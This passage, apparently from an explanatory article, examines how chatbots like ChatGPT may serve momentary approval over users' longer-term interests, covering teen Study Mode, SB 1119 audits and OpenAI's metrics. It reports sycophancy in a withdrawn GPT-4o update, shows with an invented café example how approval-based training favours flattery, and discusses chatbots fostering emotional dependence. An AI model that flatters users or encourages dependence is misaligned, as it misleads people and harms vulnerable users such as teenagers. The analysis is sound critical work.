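Holding back an answer can also make a conversation longer. If a teenager seems to be shortcutting an assignment, ChatGPT for Teens can steer them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. Teenagers or parents can also schedule Study Hours, when this mode is on by default. A teenager might schedule them on Sunday for five to seven on weekdays. On Tuesday, when he would rather just have the answer, ChatGPT asks him what he has tried so far.

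Unlike a time limit on TikTok, Study Hours change what the system produces to fit a preference that Leo stated in advance. They would probably look like a failure if we judged them by minutes saved. But Leo can probably turn the mode off, as with other soft limits. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like Study Mode but doesn't say how large the gains were.

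### The update that flattered people

Companies train chatbots partly on approval. People, or software that predicts people's judgements, score sample replies, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. OpenAI later admitted that the model's replies had sometimes been "what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful".

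An invented example shows how training on approval can have this effect. Anna asks a chatbot about her plan to leave her job and open a café. The chatbot can praise the plan or point out that the rent is too high.

| Reply | Chance that she approves at once | Chance that she finds it useful a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Warning about the rent | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Suppose the company scores replies by a mixture of the two, with a weight w on later usefulness:

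Score = (1 − w) × approval now + w × usefulness later

When w is 0, praise scores 0.8 and the warning scores 0.6. When w is 0.25, praise still scores higher, at 0.675 to 0.625. The warning scores higher only when w is above one-third. With a smaller weight, the company would still be training its chatbot to flatter, just as a small weight on survey answers leaves a feed's ranking unchanged.

This can happen even if nobody at the company wants Anna to keep chatting. The company mistakes her immediate approval for what she wants, like the host who sees an empty bowl of chips and refills it. A company can therefore stop aiming for time spent and still serve momentary preferences. A usage limit wouldn't solve this, because Anna could read the praise in ten seconds and hand in her notice the next day.

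After withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback in training, and by August 2025 it was working on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. In the example, that means raising w. Data on long-term usefulness is harder to collect, because approval arrives within seconds, while a judgement about the café plan requires asking Anna a month later, when she may not reply. OpenAI's post doesn't explain how it would collect such judgements or how much weight it would give them.

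In autumn 2025 OpenAI reported that its chatbot was giving 80 per cent fewer undesired responses in conversations where users showed signs of excessive attachment to it. If the figure is right, a company can train a good deal of restraint into a chatbot's replies. But OpenAI decided which responses counted as undesired, and a fall in them doesn't show that users became less attached.

### What OpenAI counts as success

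OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means it worked. For a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", it wants ChatGPT to help the person think through the decision rather than make it for them. These stated aims are close to a policy of serving reflective preferences, even though working through the pros and cons may take much longer than getting a yes or no.

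In the same post, OpenAI says it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That measure would count both someone who practises French every evening and someone who has come to depend on ChatGPT for company as successes. OpenAI had reason to worry about the difference, because it acknowledged there that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency.

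OpenAI earns income from subscriptions, so it has less reason to prolong each session than a company whose feed is funded by advertising. A subscriber on a flat fee who chats for another hour pays nothing extra and uses more computing power. But OpenAI gains if people stay subscribed, and a person who depends on a chatbot is unlikely to cancel. Advertising would also make longer sessions more valuable, and SB 1119 allows some advertisements in chatbots for under-18s.

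OpenAI has turned part of its policy into specific rules for teenagers. Under the section on teenagers in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, ChatGPT should avoid romantic language and should not foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or can feel.

Outsiders can test rules like these more easily than they can test a feed. They could tell a chatbot a thousand times, with small variations, that they are going to bed, and count the replies that encourage them to keep talking. They would also need to test long conversations, since a chatbot might behave well with a new user but worse once someone has confided in it for weeks.

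OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models treat under-18s, and lists the areas as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. A parent couldn't tell from good results in those areas whether ChatGPT encourages dependence or makes it harder for users to leave.

SB 1119 should eventually lead to broader tests. Companies that let children use their chatbots must have an independent audit by January 2029, and the auditor must describe how the company tested whether its protections work. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many makers of companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.
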